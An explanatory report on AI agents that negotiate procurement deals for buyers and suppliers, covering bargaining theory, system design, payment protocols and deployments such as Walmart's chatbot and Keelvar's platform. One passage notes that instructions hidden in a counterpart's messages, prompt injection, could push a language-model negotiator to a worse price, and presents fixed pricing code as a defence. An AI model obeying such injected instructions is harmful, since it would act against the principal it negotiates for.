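# Negotiation between buyers' and suppliers' AI agents, and whether people can supervise it

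## What do a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent bargain over?

In automated negotiation, software makes and accepts offers on behalf of a person or a company. Researchers have built such programs since the 1990s. In recent years large companies have begun using them to settle prices and terms with suppliers, and some suppliers are starting to respond with programs of their own. The newer programs usually run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) see bargaining becoming something two such programs do with each other at machine speed.

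These programs are entering procurement, the work of buying what a company needs from other companies. In a large firm, the heads of business units decide what they need and how much they can spend. Professional buyers then look for suppliers who can deliver it and bargain with them. The resulting contract sets a price and a quantity, and usually other terms such as the delivery date, when the buyer pays, the supplier's penalty for late delivery, and how either side can end the arrangement.

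According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, companies normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, which typically account for 20% of suppliers and 80% of the budget. The rest get a standard take-it-or-leave-it deal. People in the trade call these many small purchases tail spend. Roland Berger's *Unlocking the hidden value in tail spend* (2026) puts the tail at 80–90% of vendors and about 20% of spending. McKinsey's *Long tail, big savings* reports a similar split, but counts items instead of vendors.

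Neglecting small suppliers is rational. A company that spends $100 million a year with 1,000 suppliers typically pays 80% of it to 200 of them. Those 200 receive an average of $400,000 each, and the other 800 receive $25,000. Negotiating a 5% discount with one of the 800 saves $1,250, and a few days of a skilled buyer's time can easily cost that much. An additional automated negotiation costs almost nothing, so companies tend to try automation on tail spend first.

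### The principal and the mandate

In this report, a negotiating agent is software that makes and accepts offers for somebody else, called its principal. The agent's mandate is the goals, limits and authority that the principal gives it. A program needs the authority to commit its principal to a deal to count as an agent, so one that only drafts offers for a buyer to send is a tool.

*Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) describes an online marketplace, built at the MIT Media Lab, in which people created agents to buy and sell for them. The owner of a selling agent set its mandate on a web form: a desired price, a lowest acceptable price, a date to sell by, and one of three curves for lowering the asking price from the first to the second. The agent opened at the desired price and lowered it along the curve until somebody accepted or time ran out. Owners could also require their approval before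 a deal became final.

A language model's mandate can be ordinary prose. Liang and Xu treat the prompt, the written instructions that a company gives the model, as the mandate. The article *Agentic markets* describes newer agents as inferring their users' preferences from loosely stated goals and then carrying out the transaction. This is convenient, and it moves some of the decision from the principal to the agent. For example, if the instruction is "Get us a good price on connectors, but keep the supplier happy", the agent has to choose a number itself.

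### One price, two sides

The most important number in any mandate is the reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a supplier will accept. It normally comes from what the party would do without the deal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which a shipper's reservation price is the sale price of its goods minus what the goods cost. A shipper that bought goods for $2,000 and can sell them for $5,000 will pay up to $3,000 to have them carried, and would rather leave them in the warehouse than pay more. Each side in the simulation also has a target, an ambitious price that it hopes for but does not need.

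Suppose a manufacturer wants 10,000 parts. Another source would charge it $10.00 apiece, so $10.00 is its ceiling. The supplier would lose money below $8.40, so that is its floor. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The gap is $1.60 a part, so the surplus on the whole order is $16,000.

The price divides the surplus between the two sides without changing its size, because every dollar the buyer pays goes to the supplier. At $9.20 each side gains $8,000. At $9.00 the buyer gains $10,000 and the supplier $6,000, and each one-cent change in price shifts $100 from one side to the other. Outside the range, one side would do better not to sign. At $10.50, for example, the buyer is $5,000 worse off than with no contract. Economists call such a loss-making contract individually irrational. A competent human buyer rarely signs one knowingly, but a program signs one whenever it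 misjudges its principal's limit or the limit in its mandate is wrong.

If price were the only term, bargaining would be a pure tug-of-war. Other terms change that. Let both limits above assume that the buyer pays 60 days after delivery, and say the two sides have provisionally settled on $9.00, an invoice of $90,000. The manufacturer borrows at 4% a year, so each day of earlier payment costs it about $10. The supplier is smaller and borrows at 12%, so the same day is worth about $30 to it. Writing p for the price and t for the number of days by which payment moves forward, the two gains are roughly:

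- buyer: 10,000 × (10.00 − p) − 10t
- supplier: 10,000 × (p − 8.40) + 30t

Add them together and the price drops out. What remains is 16,000 + 20t. If the buyer pays on delivery, t is 60 and the surplus grows from $16,000 to $17,200. The supplier can then cut its price by 12 cents, giving back $1,200 of the $1,800 it gained, and both sides finish $600 ahead of where they were. (The smaller invoice changes the interest slightly, which the sums ignore.)

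Procurement teams already program negotiating software to trade earlier payment for a discount, one of the trade-offs that MIT Sloan Management Review lists. Research competitions have long used a similar approach, scoring each offer by adding up the values of its terms. This works only if the agent knows what each term is worth to its principal, and a mandate that sets only a price limit doesn't include that information.

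### Patience

How the surplus is divided depends on the bargaining procedure, which is usually alternating offers. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts it, walks away or makes a counteroffer, to which the first side can respond in the same way. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that if delay reduces the value of a deal and both sides know everything about each other, only one outcome is consistent with rational play.

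Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, has two players divide a pie of size 1. Each has a discount factor, a measure of patience. A factor of 0.95 means that a dollar agreed one round later is worth 95 cents now. Call the first proposer's factor d1 and the other side's d2. Suppose the first proposer can secure a share x whenever it is its turn to propose, and the other side can secure y on its own turns. A responder who refuses gets y one round later, worth d2·y today. The proposer therefore offers exactly d2·y, which is just enough, and keeps x = 1 − d2·y. The same reasoning on the other side's turn gives y = 1 − d1·x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

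x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If the manufacturer makes the first offer and has a discount factor of 0.95 against the supplier's 0.90, it gets 0.10/0.145, or about 69%, of the $16,000. That is $11,034, which puts the price near $8.90. If the supplier makes the first offer instead, the price is about $8.95, only 5 cents higher. Patience matters far more than who goes first. If the two discount factors are swapped and the manufacturer still makes the first offer, the price rises to $9.45.

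Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed sum. A first proposer with the lower cost gets everything, while one with the higher cost gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost for one round.

Speed affects the formula through the discount factors. If a round takes a day, the factors in the example correspond to losing value at about 5.1% and 10.5% a day. If it takes a second, almost no value is lost between offers, so both factors are very close to 1 and making the first offer gives almost no advantage. The manufacturer still gets the larger share because it is more patient. Its share settles at 10.5/(5.1 + 10.5), or about 67%, whoever starts. Speed alone would therefore not lead the two agents to an even split.

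Delay costs a software agent nothing itself, so it isn't obvious what patience means for one. Liang and Xu separate the principal's real cost of delay from the patience written into the agent's prompt. Human negotiators had to be patient or fake it, but a company can write whatever level of patience it likes into the prompt.

### What neither side will tell

In Rubinstein's model, the players agree on the first offer because each can work out what the other would do in every later round, so waiting gains them nothing. Real negotiations take longer and sometimes collapse, in large part because reservation prices are secret. A buyer willing to pay up to $10.00 has every reason to act as if its limit were $9.00, so the supplier can't trust what the buyer says about its limit. But the supplier can hold out for a high price and see whether the buyer accepts. A buyer with more to gain from a deal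 loses more from each round of waiting, so it tends to accept earlier. A buyer can therefore show weak demand more credibly by waiting than by talking, though waiting uses up part of the surplus.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no bargaining procedure can avoid this waste. They considered one seller, one buyer and a single object, where each side's valuation is private and can fall anywhere within a range that overlaps the other's. Unless an outsider pays a subsidy, no procedure can meet three conditions at once: neither side gains by misstating its valuation, neither expects to lose by taking part, and the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The proof covers every set of rules because a procedure in which both sides report their valuations honestly to a go-between can reproduce the result of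 any bargaining game between rational players.

In their worked example, both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Even the best possible procedure then produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so trades that would benefit both sides by a smaller total amount don't happen. A simple game reaches this optimum. Both sides name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint.

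Suppose the two companies play that game over the parts, with the order treated as one object, and each knows only that the other's limit is between $8 and $12. They trade only if the manufacturer's ceiling is above the supplier's floor by at least a quarter of that range, or $1.00. If the supplier's floor is $8.40 and the manufacturer's ceiling is $10.00, the supplier asks for about $9.27, the manufacturer bids about $9.67, and they trade at $9.47. If the ceiling is $9.20 instead, the manufacturer bids $9.13 and there is no deal, although one would have been worth $8,000 to the two companies together. Across all possible pairs of limits, about 44% of the worthwhile trades fail. Those trades have the smallest gains, so their failure loses roughly 16% of the potential surplus.

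The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each valuation can take only two values and a fixed price works perfectly. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade becomes possible when the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or when the deal is large enough relative to their wealth to change how they value money. This probably helps a small supplier with one big customer more than a multinational buying brackets. In most procurement, though, some good deals will still fail even between flawless negotiators, whether they are people or software. Secrecy also prevents good trades over payment terms, because when a supplier hides how badly it needs cash, the buyer can't tell that a deal to provide it is possible.

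### From playing cards to supply chains

The MIT group tested its marketplace on the public in October 1996. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes how 171 visitors at a symposium each received three objects and some play money, and created agents to trade for six hours. They made 625 agents, of which 510 closed a deal. When somebody spread a rumour that everyone would receive a free watch at the end of the day, owners rushed to change their watch-buying agents' instructions, and the price of watches fell sharply until people learned the rumour was false. Offers were binding, and some visitors bought more than they could pay for, partly because their agents had separate price limits and no shared budget. The group had already simplified the agents after early user tests, because people disliked handing a purchase to something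 they could not predict. Chavez and colleagues concluded that trust, more than the state of AI, would limit how sophisticated such agents could become.

Other researchers studied prices posted by software. In *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999), Greenwald and Kephart expected sellers to respond to shopbots, programs that compare prices for shoppers, with "pricebots" that set prices automatically. In simulations from *Shopbot Economics*, which they presented the same year, pricebots that each chose the most profitable price at the moment fell into repeating price wars.

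After that the field advanced largely through contests. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes a game in the Trading Agent Competition in which agents ran small computer manufacturers that competed for both components and customers. The International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has run since 2010. It began with 7 participants and has had more than 850 in all, as Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) report in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. Its supply chain league comes close to real procurement. Agents run simulated factories and bargain with several partners at once over price and quantity, and in one track over delivery dates as well. They pay penalties when they fail to deliver. In 2025, for the second year running, the winners relied on rules of thumb about the business and largely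 did without elaborate models of their opponents. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe a strategy with no learning and no opponent model that beat the strongest entries from four editions of the competition. Haggling over well-defined terms evidently does not take much intelligence. Language models add the ability to work from loose instructions and to bargain in ordinary language.

A single procurement chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once, day and night, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. If those were 2,000 orders the size of the one for parts, and the ceiling in every mandate were 50 cents too high, the company could overpay by $5,000 an order, or $10 million in total. A buyer who spent five minutes checking each deal would need 167 hours, about a month of working days. An approval box like the one on the Kasbah form suits a person selling a playing card better than a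 company running thousands of negotiations. Can people supervise trade at this speed closely enough to catch a bad price before it is in hundreds of contracts?

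## How does a negotiation between two agents run, and what keeps it running day and night?

A person can catch a bad price only where the process still involves people. In the most automated systems, someone sets the limits beforehand and reviews a deal only if the software gets stuck. The manufacturer's order for 10,000 parts shows what happens in between.

The negotiation uses both fixed code and a language model. Fixed code follows rules that programmers wrote in advance, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A language model can read and write ordinary prose, but its answers vary, and nobody can list beforehand everything it might write.

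### From low stock to payment

A negotiation starts with a trigger, such as stock falling below a set level, a contract nearing its end, or a change in the price of a metal. Fixed code can detect all of these by comparing two numbers or dates. The Japanese technology company NEC (2025) sells a service that scans a manufacturer's orders, picks out those whose delivery dates or quantities need to change, and generates proposals for the suppliers. A language model helps when the trigger is text. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes tools that detect tariff announcements in real time. A person or program then has to read the announcement and work out which of the buyer's parts it covers.

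The buyer's agent must next find a supplier's agent to negotiate with. Fixed code can take names from a list of approved suppliers and check a digital signature to confirm that a supplier's agent is genuine. If several agents could do the job, a language model may read their published descriptions and choose which to contact.

Then the agent loads its mandate. *Negotiation Automation Platform* (Morinaga, Nakadai and colleagues, 2023) explains how NEC's technology does this. A person sets the policy and strategy. Code uses the company's stock levels, production plans and target profits to build a formula that scores any possible deal and to set the range of acceptable ones. It also uses logs of past negotiations to predict how the other side will behave. The supplier sees the offers but none of the internal data. A language model has to turn any loosely worded instructions into priorities.

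Suppose the manufacturer's agent opens at $8.40 and the supplier's agent asks for $9.30. If each then moves halfway towards the other's last offer, the next four offers are $8.85, $9.08, $8.96 and $9.02, and the two soon meet at $9.00. But if the supplier's agent refused to move, the manufacturer's agent would follow this rule all the way up to the supplier's price. Better strategies therefore consider how much the other side is conceding, and fixed code prevents the manufacturer's agent from offering more than its ceiling.

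Designers differ on whether a language model should choose these numbers. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the model made every offer and decided when to accept. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a simulator sets the test counterpart's action and price, and the language model only writes a message to match, under instructions to change neither.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) compares the two designs in bargaining over freight rates. A fixed pricing strategy performed about as well as a language model that set prices itself. But the model retracted earlier offers an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, and the fixed strategy never did. The model was small by current standards and had no instruction against retracting offers, so a better model with better instructions would probably retract fewer. Fixed pricing also has an advantage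 that doesn't depend on the quality of the model. The pricing code never reads the other side's messages, so instructions hidden in them, an attack known as prompt injection, can't make it offer a worse price.

Once one side accepts, the software has to record what the two agreed, which is difficult when they negotiated in prose. Liang and Xu had a language model read each conversation and extract the quantity and the payment, and code then checked that both were positive numbers. In four negotiations, an older and weaker model put the price per unit in the field for the total payment. On the order for parts, that mistake would turn a $90,000 contract into a $9 one and still pass the check, because 9 is a positive number. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, avoid the extraction step. In their simulated market, every message includes a machine-readable contract that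 lists the price and all other terms, and a deal exists only when both sides propose identical contracts. A misplaced price could get through only if the other agent repeated it.

Finally, code writes the agreed terms into the purchasing system, which issues the order. Ordering and payment don't need a language model, and companies mostly have the systems for them already. The investment firm Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026) points to electronic data interchange (EDI), which companies' computers have used since the 1990s to exchange orders and invoices. Before a payment, accounting software commonly performs a three-way match, which compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery record, and releases the money if they agree.

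### Sentences, forms and bundles

Free text is the most flexible format. A supplier can write that half the parts could ship in March if the buyer accepts an older finish, even if there is no field for finishes. Free text also works with the many small suppliers who have no agent and answer by email. But it can be ambiguous, as the misplaced unit prices show, and any message could be used for manipulation. Liang and Xu found that removing free text shifted surplus towards buyers with some models and towards sellers with others.

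A structured offer is a form with a field for each term. Code can check it instantly, and both sides can store the same record. Holland (2026), in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market*, argues that language models don't make structured data unnecessary, because agents working at scale need reliable precision. Holland runs Keelvar, a company that sells sourcing software built on structured data, but the argument is sound for standard parts and freight. However, structured offers limit the agents to bargaining over terms that somebody thought of beforehand. Many research systems use prose for explanation and a form for the binding terms. For tail spend, this looks like the sensible compromise, provided that the form takes precedence whenever the two conflict.

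In combinatorial bidding, a supplier prices bundles as well as single items. Keelvar gives the example of a retailer that needs a truck from Chicago to Detroit and a manufacturer that needs one from Detroit to Chicago. Say a carrier spends $1,000 on either trip if the truck comes back empty, and $1,100 on the round trip with both loads. It can offer both trips for $1,300. Each customer pays $650 instead of at least $1,000, and the carrier makes $200. The offer has to be all or nothing, because if the carrier bid $650 on each trip separately and won only one, it would lose $350.

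Two agents haggling over one trip would never find this saving. But someone has to collect the bids and choose the best combination of winners, so the method is closer to an auction than to a conversation between two parties. The number of possible bundles also grows quickly, and 20 items make more than a million. Suppliers bid on only a few of them, and specialised optimisation code picks the winners. Keelvar sells such code and expects this kind of bidding to replace chat between machines. Bundle bidding makes most sense where a supplier's costs depend on what else it wins, as in trucking, and adds little to a one-off order for connectors.

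### What the standards cover

Agents from different companies also need a common way to find each other, trade and pay. Forrester's *B2B Will Be The Proving Ground For Agentic Payments* divides the emerging standards into those for discovery, commerce and payment, and advises companies not to commit to a single one.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, lets agents find each other and hand over work. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Each agent publishes a card, a file that lists what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The issuer can sign the card so that others can verify its identity. According to Ghumare's guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), an agent that has read the card then sends a task, which moves through defined states such as "submitted", "working",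 "input required" and "completed". Neither agent sees the other's model, memory or plans, which suits bargaining because each side has a reservation price to hide.

A2A doesn't define an offer. It has no standard field for a price, a quantity or a delivery date, and no rule about when an offer becomes binding. Two agents can put all of this into a message as structured data, but their owners first have to agree on the format.

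The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers how an agent proves its authority. It uses "mandate" in a narrower sense, for a signed digital record of what somebody has approved. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes separate mandates for the purchase and the payment, each of which can be open or closed. If nobody will be there to approve the final deal, the buyer signs open mandates with limits, such as up to 10,000 parts at no more than $10.00 each. Once the agent finds a deal, the seller signs a record of exactly what it is selling. The agent then signs closed mandates tied to that record by a digital fingerprint, which would no longer match if anybody altered the terms. Before the sale goes through, the seller and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the buyer's limits.

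AP2 requires fixed code to make these checks, even if the seller's agent runs on a language model. It also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless the other side has rejected the previous one, so that one approval can't pay for several purchases. The protocol doesn't cover how the agent chooses a purchase or haggles over it, or how one buying agent passes authority to another. The signatures therefore show only that a deal stayed within the buyer's limits. If somebody mistakenly set the ceiling at $10.50, a bad deal at $10.40 would pass every check.

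AP2 defines roles for a shopper, a merchant and the companies that process the payment, which fit a large manufacturer awkwardly. Inriver's *Why B2B agentic commerce can’t run on retail protocols* (2026) argues that two related retail standards have the same problem. They assume one buyer, one payment method and one posted price, whereas a company has prices negotiated for its own account, a chain of approvals and a request for a quote. Inriver has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells product-data software to suppliers, but it also cites Deloitte's finding that no standard yet leads in trade between companies.

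The closest thing to a bargaining standard is eNegotiation, from UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body for trade standards. As Morinaga and colleagues describe it, eNegotiation defines the messages that agents exchange while they bargain. It also covers linked negotiations, where one negotiation contains others, the buyer will choose one of several, or one has to wait for another's result. A newer candidate, the Universal PunchOut Protocol, is meant to guide AI agents through companies' purchasing systems. It was still in development in May, when TechIntelPro's *TradeCentric Launches UPOP* (2026) reported the announcement. In the meantime, a company can do without a shared standard by using a platform such as Keelvar, where both agents follow one vendor's rules.

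### Running without a break

Most of an ordinary negotiation is spent waiting for replies. In a trial that Morinaga and colleagues describe, NEC's agent negotiated for a real company with a person at one of its suppliers, over changes in demand that the researchers had invented. A request to increase one order, which normally took five days, took 46 seconds with the agent, because the person at the supplier no longer had to wait hours or days for a reply to each email. In a later trial covering about 1,300 parts, NEC cut the time per negotiation to roughly 80 seconds, and 95% of the agreements needed no help from purchasing staff.

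Two agents can negotiate through the night, whereas an agent dealing with a person has to stop when that person goes home. This has started to happen on Keelvar's platform, where, by Holland's count, suppliers' agents took part in 74 sourcing events in December 2025 and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of all events that month. A sourcing event runs from a request for bids until a bidder wins. Suppliers program their pricing rules once, and their agents then bid and respond to feedback as requests arrive, even at 2 a.m. or on a public holiday.

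Half of all events on the platform finish within about two hours. Holland also reports that the average duration fell from 26 days in early 2023 to under two days in mid-2026, but that drop overstates how much faster a given purchase has become. The number of events grew more than sixteenfold over the same period, mostly because agents began handling small purchases that nobody had put out to bid before.

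Requiring human approval makes negotiations wait for office hours again. If two agents settle on a price at 6 p.m. and the person who must approve it arrives at 9 a.m. the next morning, an 80-second negotiation takes 15 hours. According to Revilla and Saenz, a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart's software settles replenishment terms for some frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval.

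Negotiations that run at the same time draw on the same money and goods, so agents can commit more than is available. A supplier with 10,000 parts in stock could promise all of them to each of five customers in the same minute. Some visitors to the MIT marketplace overspent in a similar way. The usual remedy is a central record of uncommitted stock and budget, where each agent has to reserve what it needs before it makes an offer that the other side can accept.

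### A metal price rises by 3%

Because the agents run continuously, a signed price may also be reopened. Suppose the manufacturer has 400 contracts, each for 10,000 metal parts at $9.00 each, for a total of $36 million, and none of the parts have been made yet. Metal accounts for $3.00 of the supplier's cost per part, and every contract allows a new price if a metal index moves by at least 2.5%. If the index rises by 3% one night, all 400 contracts can be repriced.

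In 250 of the contracts, a formula sets the new price, so there is nothing to negotiate. The formula adds 3% of the metal cost, or 9 cents, to the old price, which gives $9.09. Fixed code on each side calculates this price, and the two systems confirm that their results match.

The other 150 contracts only give each side the right to reopen the price. The supplier's code raises its price floor from $8.40 to $8.49. The supplier's agent asks for $9.25, citing the cost of metal. The manufacturer's agent reads the message, and its code calculates that metal accounts for only 9 cents of the 25-cent increase. The agent offers $9.04.

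The outcome depends largely on whether the manufacturer's ceiling, the price another source would charge, has moved from $10.00. If that source buys the same metal, its price probably rises to about $10.09. The whole bargaining range then moves up by 9 cents, and dividing the surplus in the same proportions gives $9.09. If the other source has guaranteed $10.00 for the quarter, the ceiling stays put and the surplus shrinks from $1.60 a part to $1.51. The same division then gives about $9.06, so the supplier absorbs more than a third of the increase. A buyer's agent that doesn't refresh its outside quotes can't determine which case applies.

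If each message takes ten seconds, a six-message exchange takes a minute. The 150 negotiations run at the same time, so all 400 contracts can have new prices within a few minutes. A human buyer who spent an hour on each negotiation would need about a month. If every price ends at $9.09, the manufacturer will pay $360,000 more, or 1% of the total.

The manufacturer's sales agent could then reopen contracts with customers to recover the $360,000, and those customers could do the same with their own customers. Morinaga and colleagues describe a similar chain for delivery dates, in which a customer asks for faster delivery, the factory turns to its component supplier, and that supplier turns to its own suppliers.

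If the index falls back the next day, all 400 contracts reopen and the process runs in reverse. Without the 2.5% threshold, even the smallest movement in the index would reopen them, so this one line in the contract largely determines how often the agents bargain.

### Offers take seconds, parts take weeks

Liang and Xu point out that a round of offers between language models takes seconds, while human review and approval take longer. Production, delivery and payment are slower still. If the supplier needs five weeks to make the parts and one to deliver them, and the manufacturer pays 60 days later, the money moves 102 days after the agents agree. The price of a part could change several times before the supplier makes it.

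The supplier's costs may not follow the index that closely either. If it bought its metal two months ago, the overnight rise hasn't yet cost it anything. For this reason, contracts often use a monthly or quarterly average of the index, which also gives the agents fewer occasions to bargain.

The delay before payment gives people time to find a mistake, but comparing the invoice with the order won't reveal every one. Suppose a programmer had applied the 3% to the whole price instead of to the metal. Each part would cost $9.27, and the manufacturer would overpay by $720,000 across the 400 contracts. The three-way match would still release every payment, because the order and the invoice would show the same wrong price.

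## Where are such agents in use, and what do they save?

As of late 2026, AI agents that bargain with human suppliers are an established commercial product. Walmart has used one since 2021, and dozens of other large companies have since adopted them. Negotiations with agents on both sides are much newer, and the best-documented cases are on Keelvar's platform.

### Walmart's chatbot

Pactum makes Walmart's agent. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, reports that Pactum's negotiation experts first ask a customer which price, delivery, payment and quality terms it wants, which trade-offs it would accept and which limits it won't cross. A chatbot then puts questions and offers to a person at the supplier. MIT Sloan Management Review describes tools of this kind as deterministic, so they can't produce surprise results. Walmart's experience is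 therefore weak evidence of how a language model would do if it chose the offers itself.

*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, Lacity and colleagues (Harvard Business Review, November 2022), is the researchers' own account of a pilot at Walmart Canada. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarizes its main results. The three-month pilot involved five buyers and 89 suppliers of goods and services that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of invited suppliers, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated, and its payment terms lengthened to an average of 35 days. Talking Logistics gives the number of invited suppliers as 100, so these results come from roughly 60 deals.

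Later articles report different figures, mostly because they describe a later period. Many of them say that 68% of suppliers agreed. That figure already appears in the summary of the 2022 article, as the result "so far", when Walmart had moved beyond the pilot. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* distinguishes the pilot from the later stage and adds that the chatbot had spread to the United States, Chile and South Africa.

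Walmart's 3% saving dates from 2023. Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech retelling of a Bloomberg story, attributes the figure to Walmart and measures the saving from the end of 2021. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* takes the same number from a Pactum press release. MIT Sloan Management Review later put Walmart's average savings from the chatbot at 7% to 10%, after the chatbot had begun negotiating with mid-tier suppliers, who may have more room to cut prices. In 2021, Pactum's co-founder told Kahn that Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in "profitability" per deal, which isn't the same as a lower price.

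Darren Carithers, a Walmart vice president, said that the software cut negotiations from weeks or months to days, which fits the 11 days in the pilot. Procurement Magazine (2026) mentions supplier negotiations that "should take minutes", but it is referring to procurement in general.

Even the results of the supplier survey vary between reports. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. In the press release that PYMNTS cites, 83% found it easy to use.

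### Who else uses them

Pactum lists Honeywell, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize USA, the water and waste company SUEZ and the industrial gas producer Linde among its customers. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports more than 2,500 negotiations for Honeywell, covering nearly $500 million of spending. Maersk uses a chatbot mainly for inland transport on routes with too little traffic to justify an auction. Maersk chooses a supplier for each region in advance, and the chatbot negotiates when Maersk needs that supplier. According to Revilla and Saenz, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used agents for maintenance and operations contracts while leaving the critical decisions to people.

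Newer products also handle ordinary email. In September, Vertice launched an agent that negotiates software purchases by email in the customer's style, either by itself or with a person reviewing each round (Vertice, 2026). Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes Duvo.ai, whose clients include the British retailer Holland & Barrett. When a supplier emails a price increase, Duvo.ai estimates what the product should cost from materials, labour, transport and packaging, and accepts or rejects the new price. If the supplier gets angry or turns down too many offers, a person takes over. "You cannot expect this to be fully autonomous," Duvo.ai's chief executive, Tomas Cupr, told Modern Retail.

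The start-up Lio gives its agent even less autonomy at first, its chief executive, Vladimir Keil, said in an October 2026 interview (reported in Chinese by 鲍 in *a16z对话*). A person initially approves what the agent proposes in every round. As customers come to trust the agent, they let it negotiate alone, first on purchases of a few thousand dollars and eventually on some worth hundreds of thousands.

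Retailers are more reserved than the companies selling to them. When Modern Retail asked Walmart about AI in June 2026, a spokesperson called merchandising "personal, local and human" and talked about freeing staff from routine work. The article's information about Walmart's negotiating agent came from Pactum's website. Guitar Center saw opportunities in working with vendors but still communicated with them through purchase orders and shipping notices. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale, and the trade press cites these three companies repeatedly. Most companies are at an earlier stage. *The Future Of Procurement* (2026), by the consultancy AlixPartners, reports that about 5% of the chief procurement officers it surveyed had fully deployed AI of any kind across procurement and 60%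 were planning or piloting it.

### Agents on both sides

Keelvar counted 1,420 two-sided events in July 2026, nearly three times as many as in June. An event counts as two-sided if at least one supplier bids through an agent, so a human bidder may still have won it. Holland warns that monthly figures jump when a single supplier switches on a new category, and prefers the three-month average of 668.

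These agents mostly sell freight, parcel delivery, packaging and maintenance supplies. Buyers request these often and at short notice, and suppliers price them by formula. A haulier's agent can calculate a bid from a base rate, a distance and a fuel surcharge, then lower it within set limits when the buyer's agent reports that the bid ranks third. This counts as negotiation between two agents here, but it is more like automatic bidding than two language models haggling over an order for parts. Holland predicts that more than half of Keelvar's events will have agents on both sides by the end of 2027, up from about 8% in July.

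There is little evidence of such agents in use outside Keelvar. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) cites a 2023 news report that AI agents had started negotiating legal contracts with each other. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* describes a marketplace with agents for both buyers and sellers, but students built it as a project.

### Where a saving can come from

The largest gain probably comes from negotiations that nobody would otherwise have held. Keil said that before agents, large companies didn't care about purchases under $50,000, and he advised other start-ups to send bills for $40,000 because nobody would have time to haggle. Vertice found that three in four small software contracts renew without review. Buyers also have little experience with goods they purchase only occasionally, as the researcher Tim Baarslag points out in CWI's *Negotiating with a robot*.

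Agents also reduce the labour in each deal. The company in the first section spends $20 million a year with 800 small suppliers. If 68% of them agree to an average cut of 3%, the figures Walmart reported, the company makes 544 deals and saves $408,000. At $1,250 of a buyer's time per deal, human negotiators would cost $680,000, which is more than the deals save.

Software is cheaper, but its fees can still exceed the first year's gains. In 2021 Pactum offered two plans. The first charged $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 per successful negotiation. The second charged $120,000 a year or a quarter of the first year's gains, whichever was greater. Under the first plan, even at the lowest fee per deal, the company would pay $446,400 and lose money in the first year. Under the second, it would pay $120,000 and keep $288,000, before counting its own staff's time. That is worth having, but it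 is about 0.3% of the company's $100 million in total spending. Prices may well have fallen since 2021.

The remaining gains come from better-matched terms. Jacob Gorm Larsen, then Maersk's head of digital procurement, told Kahn that a chatbot can find out what each side values by having them choose between alternatives, whereas an auction on price alone reveals little about delivery times or payment. In return for discounts, Walmart's suppliers have received earlier payment, better termination conditions or a chance to sell more. Trades like these can leave both sides better off, as earlier payment did in the order for parts.

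In Walmart's pilot, however, payment terms got longer, and Pactum now sells longer terms as a benefit in their own right. It calculates that paying 10 days later on $1 billion of annual spending frees about $27 million in cash. The buyer still owes this money but keeps it for longer. If the buyer borrows at 4%, the delay is worth about $1.1 million a year to it. If its suppliers borrow at 12%, the delay costs them about $3.3 million a year. Together they lose about $2.2 million a year, unless the buyer gives the suppliers something worth more in return.

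Suppliers that accept longer payment terms from the chatbot can sometimes still get paid early. Walmart's early payment programme pays an invoice in as little as 24 hours, and the supplier's only cost is a discount that it proposes itself. A supplier that does this has in effect given Walmart a second price cut, which wouldn't show up in the chatbot's results.

### Does cheap bargaining mean more trade?

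In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that using a market has its own costs, such as finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Economists call these transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do most of this work at very little cost. They write mainly about consumers, but the logic applies to companies as well.

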